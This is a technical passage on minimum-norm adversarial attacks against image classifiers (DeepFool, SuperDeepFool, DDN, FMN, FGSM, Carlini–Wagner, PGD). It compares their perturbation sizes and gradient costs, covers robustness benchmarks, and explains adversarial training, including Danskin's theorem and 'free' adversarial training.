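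DeepFool's perturbation can also point in the wrong direction. Each step takes the shortest path to the linearised boundary from the current point, which is no longer the original image after the first step. Several steps in different directions don't usually add up to the shortest path from the original image to the boundary.

A minimal ℓ2 perturbation is parallel to the gradient of f at the point where the perturbation meets the boundary, so the cosine of the angle between them should be 1. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.89 for DeepFool on LeNet, but on two much deeper networks they measured only 0.14 (an angle of 82°) for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for a Wide ResNet. They took the gradient at the end of the perturbation, which can lie past the boundary, so some of the angle may come from the overshoot.

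### SuperDeepFool's projection

SuperDeepFool adds a step that corrects the direction. Once DeepFool has crossed the boundary, the attack computes the gradient g of f at that point and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along g:

r_new = ( r·g / ‖g‖₂² ) · g

In the two-pixel example, the perturbation r = (−0.5, −0.5) also ends on the boundary, but it has length 0.71 and points in the wrong direction. With g = (3, 1), r·g is −2, so projecting r onto g gives −0.2 × (3, 1) = (−0.6, −0.2), the minimal perturbation.

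In a deep network, the boundary is curved, so g at the crossing point only estimates the right direction. The projection also multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of its angle to g, so the new point may fall back on the correct side of the boundary. DeepFool then runs again from that point, followed by another projection. The attack ends when the model misclassifies the projected point, usually within five or six rounds.

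Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried several ways of combining the two steps. They got the smallest perturbations by running DeepFool until it reached the boundary, then applying a single projection, and repeating. Three projections after every DeepFool step did worse than one, possibly because the extra projections undid progress towards the boundary. Projections alone could shrink the perturbation to zero.

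### DDN and FMN: adjusting the norm at each step

Rony and colleagues avoid the penalty constant by separating the direction of the perturbation from its length. Their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), starts with a norm of ε = 1 and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image, scale it to length α and add it to the perturbation.
2. Multiply ε by 0.95 if the current image fools the model, and by 1.05 if it doesn't.
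3. Rescale the perturbation to length ε and clip the pixel values to the valid range.

After a fixed number of iterations, the attack returns the smallest perturbation that fooled the model. The step length α falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run.

The first step closely resembles a step of ℓ2 PGD. But PGD keeps ε fixed and shortens the perturbation only when it is longer than ε, while DDN changes ε every iteration and also lengthens perturbations that are shorter than ε. The loss affects only the direction, so DDN doesn't need to balance it against the perturbation's size.

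On the two-pixel model, the gradient points the right way from the start, so DDN only has to find the length. The clean image doesn't fool the model, so the first perturbation has length 1.05, which is more than enough to fool it. The attack then shrinks the perturbation by 5% at a time. After ten iterations, the length is 0.662, and the eleventh perturbation, at 0.629, is too short. The attack then alternates between growing and shrinking. Each pair of changes multiplies the length by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so each successful perturbation is 0.25% shorter than the last. By iteration 46, the shortest successful length is 0.6326, and the true margin is 0.6325.

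Rony and colleagues chose the factor of 5% so that 100 iterations could reach the smallest change a stored image can have, which is one brightness level in one pixel value. A norm that starts at 1 and shrinks by 5% at each iteration falls to about 0.006, which rounds to that change.

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) extends the idea to other norms. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) argue that DDN's rule of always rescaling the perturbation to length ε keeps the attack from exploring the surroundings of the image under other norms, especially those that favour changing few pixels. FMN instead treats ε as an upper limit and projects the perturbation back only when it exceeds that limit. Only the projection and the estimate of ε depend on the norm. To limit the number of changed pixels, for example, FMN keeps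 the largest changes and sets the others to zero.

FMN also replaces cross-entropy with a logit difference, and it doesn't need a starting value for ε. Until it finds its first adversarial example, it sets ε to the current size of the perturbation plus an estimate of the remaining distance to the boundary, which it calculates with the same linear approximation as DeepFool. On the two-pixel model, the first estimate is 2/√10 ≈ 0.63 under ℓ2 and 2/4 = 0.5 under ℓ∞, and both equal the true distance.

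After the first success, FMN grows or shrinks ε by a percentage, as DDN does. When it shrinks ε, it also caps the new value at the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far. As ε shrinks and grows, the image repeatedly crosses the boundary and moves along it towards a closer point. The percentage decreases over the run, which dampens the swings around the boundary. *HO-FMN* (2024), a later paper that tunes the attack's settings, describes a version that starts with no limit on ε, so nothing restricts the first steps.

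Pintor and colleagues also let the attack start from an image of another class. A ten-step binary search along the line between the two images finds a point close to the boundary, and FMN continues from there.

Another group of attacks moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. One of these is FAB, which is part of AutoAttack. FAB needs relatively few steps, but each step involves solving an optimisation problem, which takes a fair amount of computation.

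### Why FGSM's perturbations are larger

FGSM takes the sign of the gradient, so on the two-pixel model it darkens both pixels by ε:

| Perturbation | f afterwards | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal ℓ2: (−0.6, −0.2) | 0 | 0.63 | 0.6 | On the boundary |
| FGSM, ε = 0.4: (−0.4, −0.4) | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.4 | Still correct |
| FGSM, ε = 0.5: (−0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 | On the boundary |
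| FGSM, ε = 1: (−1, −1) | −2 | 1.41 | 1 | Far past the boundary |

At ε = 1, the perturbation is twice as large as necessary under ℓ∞, but its direction is not to blame. For the ℓ∞ norm, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace the DeepFool step with

r = −( f(x) / ‖w‖₁ ) · sign(w)

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the example this sum is 4, so each pixel changes by 0.5, exactly as in FGSM with ε = 0.5. On a linear model, the sign direction is therefore already the best one under ℓ∞, and FGSM overshoots only because someone fixed its length in advance. Trying several values of ε would remove the excess. Carlini and Wagner did this when they compared FGSM with their own attack.

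Under ℓ2, the sign direction makes the perturbation longer even with the best ε. In the example, FGSM needs a length of 0.71 instead of 0.63, or 12% more. For a linear model with many inputs whose weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the difference would be about 25%.

In a deep network, curvature adds an error in direction that no choice of ε can remove, because the gradient at the clean image can differ from the gradient at the nearest point of the boundary. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues separated this error from the error in length by shortening DeepFool's perturbations with a line search, which stops at the boundary but cannot change the direction. On an ordinary Wide ResNet, the line search reduced the ℓ2 size from 0.19 to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool with the same line search reached 0.09. If 0.09 is close to the true minimum, the wrong direction accounts for about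 0.07 of DeepFool's excess and the wrong length for 0.03. FGSM's direction is probably no better, since it uses only the first gradient.

The error in direction was smaller on adversarially trained networks, which fits their lower curvature. After the line search, DeepFool's perturbations were 78% longer than SuperDeepFool's on the ordinary network, but only 9% to 54% longer on three adversarially trained ones.

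## Perturbation size and computing cost, measured

Optimisation attacks use extra computation to find smaller perturbations, and Carlini and Wagner measured how much smaller. They attacked two small convolutional networks, one for MNIST (99.5% clean accuracy) and one for CIFAR-10 (80%), and Inception v3, a large ImageNet network. They used 1,000 images from each dataset and reported results for the easiest wrong class, a random one and the hardest. They searched for the smallest ε at which FGSM and its iterative version each succeeded.

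The table gives the mean perturbation size for the easiest wrong class. For the saliency-map attack, it shows the better of two versions.

| Measure | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Carlini–Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| ℓ2 | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| ℓ∞ | Carlini–Wagner | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 0.004 |
| ℓ∞ | FGSM | 0.22 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| ℓ∞ | Iterative FGSM | 0.14 | 0.0078 | 0.004 |
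| Changed pixels | Carlini–Wagner | 8.5 | 5.9 | 48 |
| Changed pixels | Saliency map | 17 | 20 | Too costly to run |

Every attack succeeded on at least 99% of the images, except the saliency-map attack on ImageNet. The three-way tie on ImageNet probably means little, because 0.004 is one brightness level out of 255, the smallest change a stored image can hold.

FGSM did much worse when it had to produce a particular wrong label. With a random target class, it succeeded on 42% of the MNIST images, 51% of the CIFAR-10 images and 2% of the ImageNet images, whatever the value of ε. The Carlini–Wagner attack always succeeded, and iterative FGSM succeeded at least 99% of the time. FGSM's mean perturbation sizes include only its successful attacks, which makes it look better than it was.

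Under ℓ∞, most of the improvement over FGSM came from taking several gradient steps. Iterative FGSM came close to the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST and found smaller perturbations than it did on CIFAR-10 for the easiest class, although Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks found closer adversarial examples in every case. The Carlini–Wagner attack had a clearer advantage under ℓ2, where DeepFool's perturbations were 1.6 to 5 times as large. But DeepFool ran once per image, while the Carlini–Wagner figure is the best of nine targeted runs per image on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and of 100 on ImageNet.

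Carlini and Wagner did not publish exact running times because some implementations ran in parallel on a graphics processor and others did not. They estimated that their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than iterative FGSM. No attack took more than a few minutes per image. That is fast enough for an attacker with one image, but adversarial training has to attack every training image repeatedly.

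### Smaller perturbations for a few dozen gradients

Later attacks found equally small perturbations with far less computation. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues first compared DeepFool with SuperDeepFool on a small CIFAR-10 network. DeepFool used an average of 14 gradient computations per image and produced a median ℓ2 perturbation of 0.15. SuperDeepFool used 32, a little more than twice as many, and reduced the median perturbation by a third, to 0.10.

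They then compared a wider set of attacks on larger networks. The set included ALMA, which adjusts its penalty constant during the run, so it doesn't need the separate search that the Carlini–Wagner attack runs. Each cell gives the median ℓ2 size, followed by the number of gradient computations.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary Wide ResNet | ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | ImageNet, adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
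|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 / 14 | 0.31 / 23 | 1.36 / 34 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 / 25 | 0.09 / 37 | 0.80 / 49 |
| ALMA | 0.10 / 100 | 0.10 / 100 | 0.85 / 100 |
| FMN | 0.11 / 100 | 0.10 / 1,000 | 0.82 / 1,000 |
| DDN | 0.13 / 100 | 0.17 / 1,000 | 1.10 / 1,000 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 / 90,000 | 0.21 / 82,667 | 1.17 / 52,000 |

On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack used 3,600 times as many gradients as SuperDeepFool and still found larger perturbations. On the same hardware, it took 735 seconds, while DDN took 1.5 and SuperDeepFool took 0.5. An optimisation attack can take about as much computation as a 25-step PGD attack, or thousands of times more.

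Extra computation also reduces perturbation size more on some models than on others. On an ordinary MNIST network, the Carlini–Wagner attack, ALMA, DDN, FMN and SuperDeepFool all reached median perturbations between 1.34 and 1.37. On an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on fewer than 5% of the images. DeepFool's median perturbation on that network was 5.31, while SuperDeepFool reached 1.37 with 52 gradients and ALMA reached 1.26 with 1,000.

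Perturbation sizes don't transfer well between experiments. For DeepFool on CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner measured a mean of 0.85, while Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found a median of 0.15 on a network with the same architecture. Each group trained its own network, and Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool. A few images with very large perturbations also raise a mean more than a median. Even within the SuperDeepFool paper, DeepFool's median on an ordinary Wide ResNet is 0.26 in one experiment and 0.19 in another. Ranking attacks on one network is more reliable than comparing sizes across papers.

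### Comparing minimal perturbations with a full budget

A perturbation that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74 before clipping. This is about 12 times DeepFool's median of 0.15 and 17 times SuperDeepFool's 0.10, but these ratios exaggerate the difference between the attacks.

Researchers usually choose the 8/255 budget to test or train robust models, but a much smaller one is enough to fool an ordinary network. In Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 test, iterative FGSM needed an average ℓ∞ perturbation of only 0.0078 for the easiest class, which corresponds to an ℓ2 length of at most 0.43. Their own ℓ2 attack needed 0.17 on the same network. Tuning the budget for each image therefore shrinks the gap between the two attacks to a factor of at most 2.5.

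Some of that remaining gap comes from the choice of norm, because FGSM changes nearly every pixel, while an attack that minimises ℓ2 length can make large changes to a few influential ones. FGSM's perturbations could be the smaller ones if measured under ℓ∞.

The gap is smaller for adversarially trained models because fooling them takes larger perturbations. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found median minimal perturbations between 0.65 and 1.19 on several such CIFAR-10 networks, so a perturbation of length 1.74 is only 1.5 to 2.7 times as long as the median minimum.

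### When the ranking changes

In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) questioned whether iterative FGSM is fast. They ran the loss functions from several attacks in the same loop against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, generating 1,000 targeted adversarial examples with each. The table shows the average number of iterations before the network returned the target class.

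| Direction of each step | Used by | Iterations with the same multiplier | Iterations with the same total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy gradient | L-BFGS | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of that gradient | Iterative FGSM, PGD | 80 | 116 |
| Gradient of the target's logit | Neither kind; added for comparison | 134 | 80 |
| Gradient of a logit difference | Carlini–Wagner | 126 | 95 |

The first experiment used the same constant multiplier for every step. The sign method did best, but mainly because its steps were much larger, since taking the sign turns tiny gradient entries into 1 or −1. The second experiment rescaled each step so that the absolute changes to all the pixel values added up to 5. The sign method then needed the most iterations, and the plain cross-entropy gradient needed the fewest and produced the smallest ℓ2 perturbations.

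The rescaling rule puts the sign method at a disadvantage. Suppose a linear model with two pixels has gradient (3, 1), and the total change allowed is 1. A step along the gradient, (0.75, 0.25), moves the output by 2.5, while a sign step, (0.5, 0.5), moves it by only 2. On a linear model, the sign step never moves the output further than the gradient step under this rule, although it is the best step under an ℓ∞ budget. The experiment therefore shows that iterative FGSM uses the total change inefficiently, but not how fast it is under the ℓ∞ budgets it was designed for.

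Ozbulak and colleagues also timed the loop. All four versions took 5.6 to 5.8 seconds for 250 iterations at equal total change. They conclude that the Carlini–Wagner attack is slow because of its extensive search, not its loss function.

A larger comparison found no attack that was best everywhere. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) broke known attacks into interchangeable parts, such as the loss, the optimiser and the random start, and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They tested these on ordinary and adversarially trained models, using seven datasets that included phishing websites, network intrusions and malware as well as images. They also counted computing time in the attacker's budget, weighting it from zero to twice as heavily as perturbation size. The ranking of the attacks changed with the data, the model's robustness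 and the threat model (the norm and the weight given to time).

On MNIST, Sheatsley and colleagues compared 192 attacks per norm by how large a perturbation each needed to push accuracy below 1%. PGD ranked 49th under ℓ∞ and the Carlini–Wagner attack 69th under ℓ2. DeepFool counted as a failure by this measure because it never reached the threshold, even though it destroyed most of the accuracy with almost no perturbation. They therefore prefer to score an attack over the whole range of budgets. DeepFool suits an attacker who wants small perturbations for most images, but not one who needs the model to misclassify every image.

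### What a small norm says about visibility

People cannot see a small enough perturbation, whatever its pattern. SuperDeepFool's median perturbation of 0.10 on CIFAR-10, spread evenly over all 3,072 values, would change each by less than half a brightness level, and rounding could remove the change. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner could make Inception v3 return any chosen label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change invisible to the eye.

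For larger perturbations, the norm is a less reliable measure of how different a picture looks. Brightening every pixel by eight levels and moving each pixel up or down by eight levels at random give the same ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes, but the first makes the picture slightly lighter and the second adds a fine grain. Shifting a detailed picture sideways by one pixel can produce a very large perturbation in either norm, although the picture looks the same.

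Carlini and Wagner found that almost all of the MNIST digits from their ℓ2 attack looked like the originals, but a 7 that the network classified as a 6 was visibly different. The attack that changed the fewest pixels left visible marks on the digits. On CIFAR-10, they could not distinguish the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ examples from the originals. This evidence is informal, because they looked at a small number of pictures themselves and did not test other viewers. It suggests that the visibility of the changes depends on the dataset and how the changes are arranged, as well as on their size.

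Sheatsley and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether these norms are meaningful even for images. They mention LPIPS as a possible replacement. LPIPS measures the distance between two images by comparing the internal features a neural network computes for each, and its designers fitted it to human judgements of similarity.

A perturbation that people overlook may still be easy for a machine to detect. Ozbulak and colleagues trained networks to distinguish genuine ImageNet pictures from adversarial ones. AlexNet, an early and fairly simple network, was right 92% of the time when the perturbations came from the sign method, but only 59% of the time when they came from the plain cross-entropy gradient. ResNet-152, a much deeper network, was right at least 95% of the time for both.

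### Minimum-norm attacks as tests of trained models

When researchers test a finished model, they attack each image only once, so they can compute many more gradients per attack than during training. An attack that searches for the minimal perturbation estimates each image's margin. From these margins, researchers can draw a robustness curve, which shows robust accuracy at every perturbation budget.

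Testing at a single budget can miss a difference between models. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that summarises neighbouring values. Both versions had a robust accuracy of zero under PGD at ε = 8/255, but SuperDeepFool's median perturbation was 0.21 with max-pooling and 0.16 without it. AutoAttack showed the same difference at the smaller budget of 2/255, where robust accuracy was 17.2% with max-pooling and 1.1% without it. DeepFool greatly overstated the difference, giving medians of 0.90 and 0.40, probably because it worked less well on the network with max-pooling.

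They also sped up AutoAttack by replacing the slowest of its four attacks with SuperDeepFool. On six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the average number of gradient computations fell from 721–1,469 to 432–715. The measured robust accuracy was equal or lower on five models, so the new set was at least as strong on those five. On the sixth it rose from 67.6% to 68.4%, so the new set missed adversarial examples that AutoAttack had found.

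AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, estimates how close an attack comes to the true margins by comparing its perturbations with the smallest successful perturbation that any attack in the pool found for each image. These smallest perturbations give the pool's best robustness curve, called the attack frontier. An attack scores 1 if it matches the frontier and less if its perturbations are larger.

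Suppose the smallest known perturbations for three correctly classified images are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and an attack finds perturbations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The frontier reaches zero accuracy at 0.6. The area under a robustness curve up to that point equals the average perturbation size, which is 0.40 for the frontier and 0.43 for the attack. The score is (0.6 − 0.43)/(0.6 − 0.40), or about 0.83. The score depends on which attacks are in the pool, because a perturbation that they all miss cannot lower any attack's score.

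Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, extended the method from single attacks to combinations. They built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks with total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 forward and backward runs per image, or 2,000 to 6,000 gradient passes. A greedy procedure chose the attacks, at each step giving more runs to whichever attack improved the average score most per extra run. It could also use runs for random restarts or for targeting particular classes. The researchers built the ensembles on 17 robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and tested them on 13 others.

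The table shows on how many of those 13 models each ensemble scored at least as well as AutoAttack:

| Norm | 4,000 runs | 12,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes) | 8 | 13 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 |

The ensembles' advantage over AutoAttack was largest under ℓ2, where the largest ensemble scored 98.4% on one ImageNet model and AutoAttack scored 93.7%. Under ℓ∞ the scores usually differed by well under one percentage point, and AutoAttack scored higher on three models even at the highest budget. AutoAttack used up to 7,566 runs per image at its standard ℓ2 budget, so the smallest ensemble was often stronger with less computation.

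The scoring somewhat favours the ensembles because the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks as they do, and because AutoAttack doesn't produce minimal perturbations. To draw a curve for AutoAttack, Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten budgets for each model and join the results with straight lines. The pool also excludes SuperDeepFool, so the comparison doesn't test the claims for that attack.

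The division between sensitivity-analysis and optimisation attacks matters less in the ensembles than one might expect. Under ℓ∞, the greedy procedure gave 80% of the smallest budget to a version of APGD, the descendant of PGD, that Scionis and colleagues had modified to search for small perturbations, and the rest to FMN. A PGD-style attack can evidently find small perturbations when its objective favours them.

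Rankings of trained models also depended on the perturbation budget ε. As ε moved away from the standard values, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two under ℓ∞. Robustness curves can cross, so a model that leads at a small budget can fall behind at a larger one. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models whose curves crossed above the standard budget, which suggests that most of the reordering under that norm happens at smaller budgets.

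They propose ranking models by the area under the whole curve, compared with the best result that any model achieved on each image. This avoids choosing an ε, but it gives equal weight to all budgets, including ones that may be irrelevant to a particular application. The score also depends on which other models are in the comparison.

### Stopping PGD early

PGD can also take a lot of computing in these tests, because guidelines recommend 1,000 or more iterations per image. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that most of those iterations are unnecessary. Successful attacks often need fewer than ten, and the median was three iterations on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 with ε = 4/255 and steps of ε/4. Three widely used software libraries run every iteration because they don't check whether the attack has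 already succeeded.

PGD wastes more computation on images where it fails, because it runs until it reaches the iteration limit. On these images it often starts to cycle through the same perturbations. For example, if the loss peaks where one pixel value has changed by 0.1 and each step has size 0.25, the change can alternate between 0 and 0.25 forever. With a fixed step size and no momentum, the next step depends only on the current perturbation, so once PGD returns to an earlier one, it repeats the same steps and can never succeed.

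Doldo and colleagues store a short code, or hash, for each perturbation and stop PGD when one recurs, because the attack has then entered a cycle. This cut PGD iterations by up to 96%, depending on the model, and gave exactly the same robust accuracy as the full run. The savings tended to be larger on ImageNet than on small images such as those in CIFAR-100. If PGD never repeats a perturbation, the method saves no gradient passes. It doesn't work for APGD, whose momentum and changing step size break the cycles. However, they report that plain PGD usually comes within one percentage point of AutoAttack's robust accuracy on ImageNet.

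## Why training loops use the cheaper attacks

Adversarial training, unlike a test of a finished model, attacks every image again in each epoch (one pass through the training data). A 100-epoch run on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 therefore needs five million attacks, so the time each attack takes largely determines the length of the run.

### Gradient passes per weight update

Ordinary training uses one gradient pass per update. FGSM training uses two, because the attack needs its own pass to compute the input gradient. Training with K-step PGD uses K + 1, one for each attack step and one for the update.

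Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, give the same count, and their timings roughly agree with it. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, training took 811 minutes without an attack, 2,053 with two steps of PGD and 5,157 with seven. Each PGD step added about 77% as much time as an ordinary update takes. A step is probably faster than a full update because the attack doesn't need the gradient for the weights.

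| Attack used in training | Gradients per attack | Passes per update | Relative to FGSM training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| FGSM | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 11 | 5.5 |
| DeepFool | 14 | 15 | 7.5 |
| SuperDeepFool | 32 | 33 | 16.5 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 101 | 50.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 1,000 steps | 9,000 | 9,001 | 4,500 |

The last row assumes that the Carlini–Wagner attack tries nine values of its penalty constant, takes 1,000 steps for each and never stops early. In *FastAT Benchmark*, a comparison of more than twenty fast training methods, Pan and Yao (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM in 1,996 seconds, or about 33 minutes. The same run with the Carlini–Wagner attack would need 4,500 times as many passes and take about 104 days, or about 90 days if each attack pass took only 77% as long as an ordinary update, as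 in Shafahi's timings.

This assumption understates the attack's running time. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured 90,000 gradients per image on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and at that rate the run would take almost three years. They say the attack needs too much computation for adversarial training.

### Why old examples stop working

Attacking each image once and reusing the stored result in every epoch would avoid most of this computation, but the model would soon classify the stored examples correctly.

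In the earlier two-pixel model, f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2, the minimal perturbation of the image (1, 1) is (−0.6, −0.2), which produces the adversarial example (0.4, 0.8) and brings f down to 0. Suppose this example is stored and training changes the model to f(x) = x₁ + 3x₂ − 2. The stored example now gives f = 0.8, so the model classifies it correctly. But the new model is no more robust than the old one, because the perturbation (−0.2, −0.6), which has the same length, now reaches the boundary.

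Adversarial examples lower a real network's accuracy much more when they are made on that network than when they are made on another one. Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, which has a clean accuracy of 87.3%, on examples from seven-step PGD. Its accuracy was 50.0% on examples made on the model itself, 64.2% on examples made on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% on examples made on a copy with ordinary training.

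These networks were trained separately, so they differ much more than one network does before and after a single update. An adversarial example made one update earlier may therefore work almost as well as a new one. But if a trainer made all the examples on an ordinary network and never replaced them, they would probably be almost harmless by the end of training.

Old perturbations can still help as starting points. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes methods that store each image's perturbation and start the next epoch's single-step attack from it. These methods need fewer attack steps, but they still have to compute a new gradient on the current weights.

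### How much slower DeepFool and SuperDeepFool would be

Serban and colleagues' speed argument against optimisation attacks applies mainly to L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner. By the counts in the table, training with DeepFool needs about 1.4 times as many passes as training with ten-step PGD, and SuperDeepFool needs three times as many. Many researchers could manage this substantial extra computation, though FGSM still needs far less than either.

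The counts for DeepFool and SuperDeepFool come from an ordinary network, and adversarial training makes a network harder to fool. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, SuperDeepFool used 46 gradients per image, which would raise the ratio to ten-step PGD from 3 to about 4.3. However, DeepFool computes gradients for several classes from one forward run, so each of its gradients may take less time than a full pass.

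PGD is also easier to schedule. The trainer chooses the number of steps, so every image in a batch finishes at the same time. DeepFool and SuperDeepFool stop when they succeed, so a batch can take as long as its most difficult image. A trainer can stop PGD at any step and still have a perturbation within the budget, but Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues warn that stopping SuperDeepFool early may leave it without an adversarial example.

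A network has been trained with SuperDeepFool by limiting the attack to six iterations and using it only in the last 60 epochs, after 200 epochs on clean images. At 33 passes per update, this schedule needs about 2,200 passes per image. Ten-step PGD would need 2,860 if used in all 260 epochs, but only 860 on the same schedule.

### Danskin's theorem and the need for high loss

Even if all attacks were equally fast, the training objective would favour one that looks for high loss. For each image, the trainer wants to reduce the worst-case loss

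φ(θ) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Gradient descent needs the gradient of φ with respect to the weights. This looks difficult to compute, because changing the weights can also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967, shows that the trainer can ignore this second effect. If δ* is the only worst perturbation, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

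The trainer can therefore find δ*, hold it fixed and update the weights as in ordinary training. The theorem requires the set of permitted perturbations to be compact (closed and bounded, for a set of images), which a norm budget guarantees. The loss must also be differentiable in the weights, and its gradient must vary continuously with both the weights and the perturbation.

In a toy model with one weight θ, one pixel and a budget of 1, a perturbation δ changes the loss by θδ − δ²/2. At θ = 0.6, the worst perturbation is δ = 0.6. For θ between −1 and 1, the worst-case change in loss is θ²/2, whose slope at θ = 0.6 is 0.6. With δ fixed at 0.6, the change in loss is 0.6θ − 0.18, which also has slope 0.6, as the theorem predicts.

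A weak attack that finds only δ = 0.2 gives a slope of 0.2, so it underestimates how quickly the worst-case loss changes. If the attack finds δ = 0, the slope is zero and training stops, although a smaller θ would reduce the worst-case loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also notes that the trainer may get a useless direction if the attack misses the maximum.

Deep networks don't fully satisfy the theorem's conditions. ReLU and max-pooling units put kinks in the loss, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on one. PGD may also stop at a local peak instead of the highest one, but Mądry and colleagues reply that the theorem still applies to a smaller set of perturbations in which the local peak is the highest. The update then makes progress against an attacker restricted to that set, but may not reduce the loss at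 a higher peak elsewhere.

A more serious problem arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Stepping against the loss gradient at one of them may not reduce the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues claimed that any of them would work, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample.

The claim can fail when two perturbations tie for the highest loss, for example with weight gradients (1, 0) and (−2, 1). A small step along (−1, 0) reduces the first loss but raises the second twice as fast, so the worst-case loss goes up, however small the step. A small step along (−1, −3) would reduce both. The proof by Mądry and colleagues shows that moving along a worst perturbation's gradient raises the worst-case loss, but it does not follow that moving the opposite way lowers it. *Extreme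 Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes the flaw to using a single adversarial example, since making the model less sensitive to one can make it more sensitive to others.

Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected update direction, which improved robustness faster early in training. They saw this benefit in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values using the average and spread of the current batch. On networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, ordinary PGD training still worked better, and they write that current theory cannot explain why. The theorem therefore explains the basic idea of adversarial training, but does not fully explain why it succeeds.

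The objective limits the size of the perturbation but doesn't reward a small one, so an attack that stops at the decision boundary usually stops too early. The cross-entropy there is only ln 2, or about 0.69, when there are two classes. It can be higher with more classes because the tied pair may share less than the whole probability, and it is 2.30 if ten classes tie.

On the original two-pixel model, FGSM with ε = 0.75 pushes the example past the boundary to f = −1, where the loss is 1.31. You and Lee note that the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the model's probabilities minus the one-hot label. For the true class, the size of this gradient is 0.73 at f = −1 and 0.50 at the boundary, so the FGSM example also produces a stronger correction than an example at the boundary.

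Training on boundary examples can still push the boundary away from an image, but the loss on those examples is a poor measure of progress. After each update, the next attack stops at the new boundary, where the two-class loss is again 0.69, whether the margin is 0.1 or 10. The trainer would have to track the size of the perturbations instead.

### Reusing gradients in "free" adversarial training

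Shafahi and colleagues found a way to run a gradient attack without any extra passes. Training software already works backwards from the loss to the network's first layer to update the weights. Continuing back to the image also gives the input gradient, with almost no extra computation.

One pass therefore gives both a weight update and an attack step, but only one attack step. To attack the same images with several steps, "free" adversarial training uses each batch m times in a row:

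1. Run one gradient pass on x + δ to get the weight gradient and the input gradient.
2. Update the weights.
3. Add ε times the sign of the input gradient to δ, and clip every entry to between −ε and ε.
4. Repeat until the batch has had m updates, then keep δ as the starting perturbation for the next batch.

Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the number of updates unchanged. With m = 8, a 200-epoch schedule becomes 25 epochs, and each image is still used in 200 updates and 200 gradient passes. Seven-step PGD training for 200 epochs would use 1,600 passes per image.

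This is only a rough substitute for PGD. Each perturbation is computed with the weights from before the latest update, so it is slightly out of date. Each step is also as large as the whole budget and δ starts at zero, so every entry of δ is always −ε, 0 or ε, and the attack cannot make the small adjustments that PGD makes. The first update on a new batch probably trains against a weak attack, because it uses a perturbation made for other images.

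Shafahi and colleagues matched PGD training on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet. The table shows robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 |
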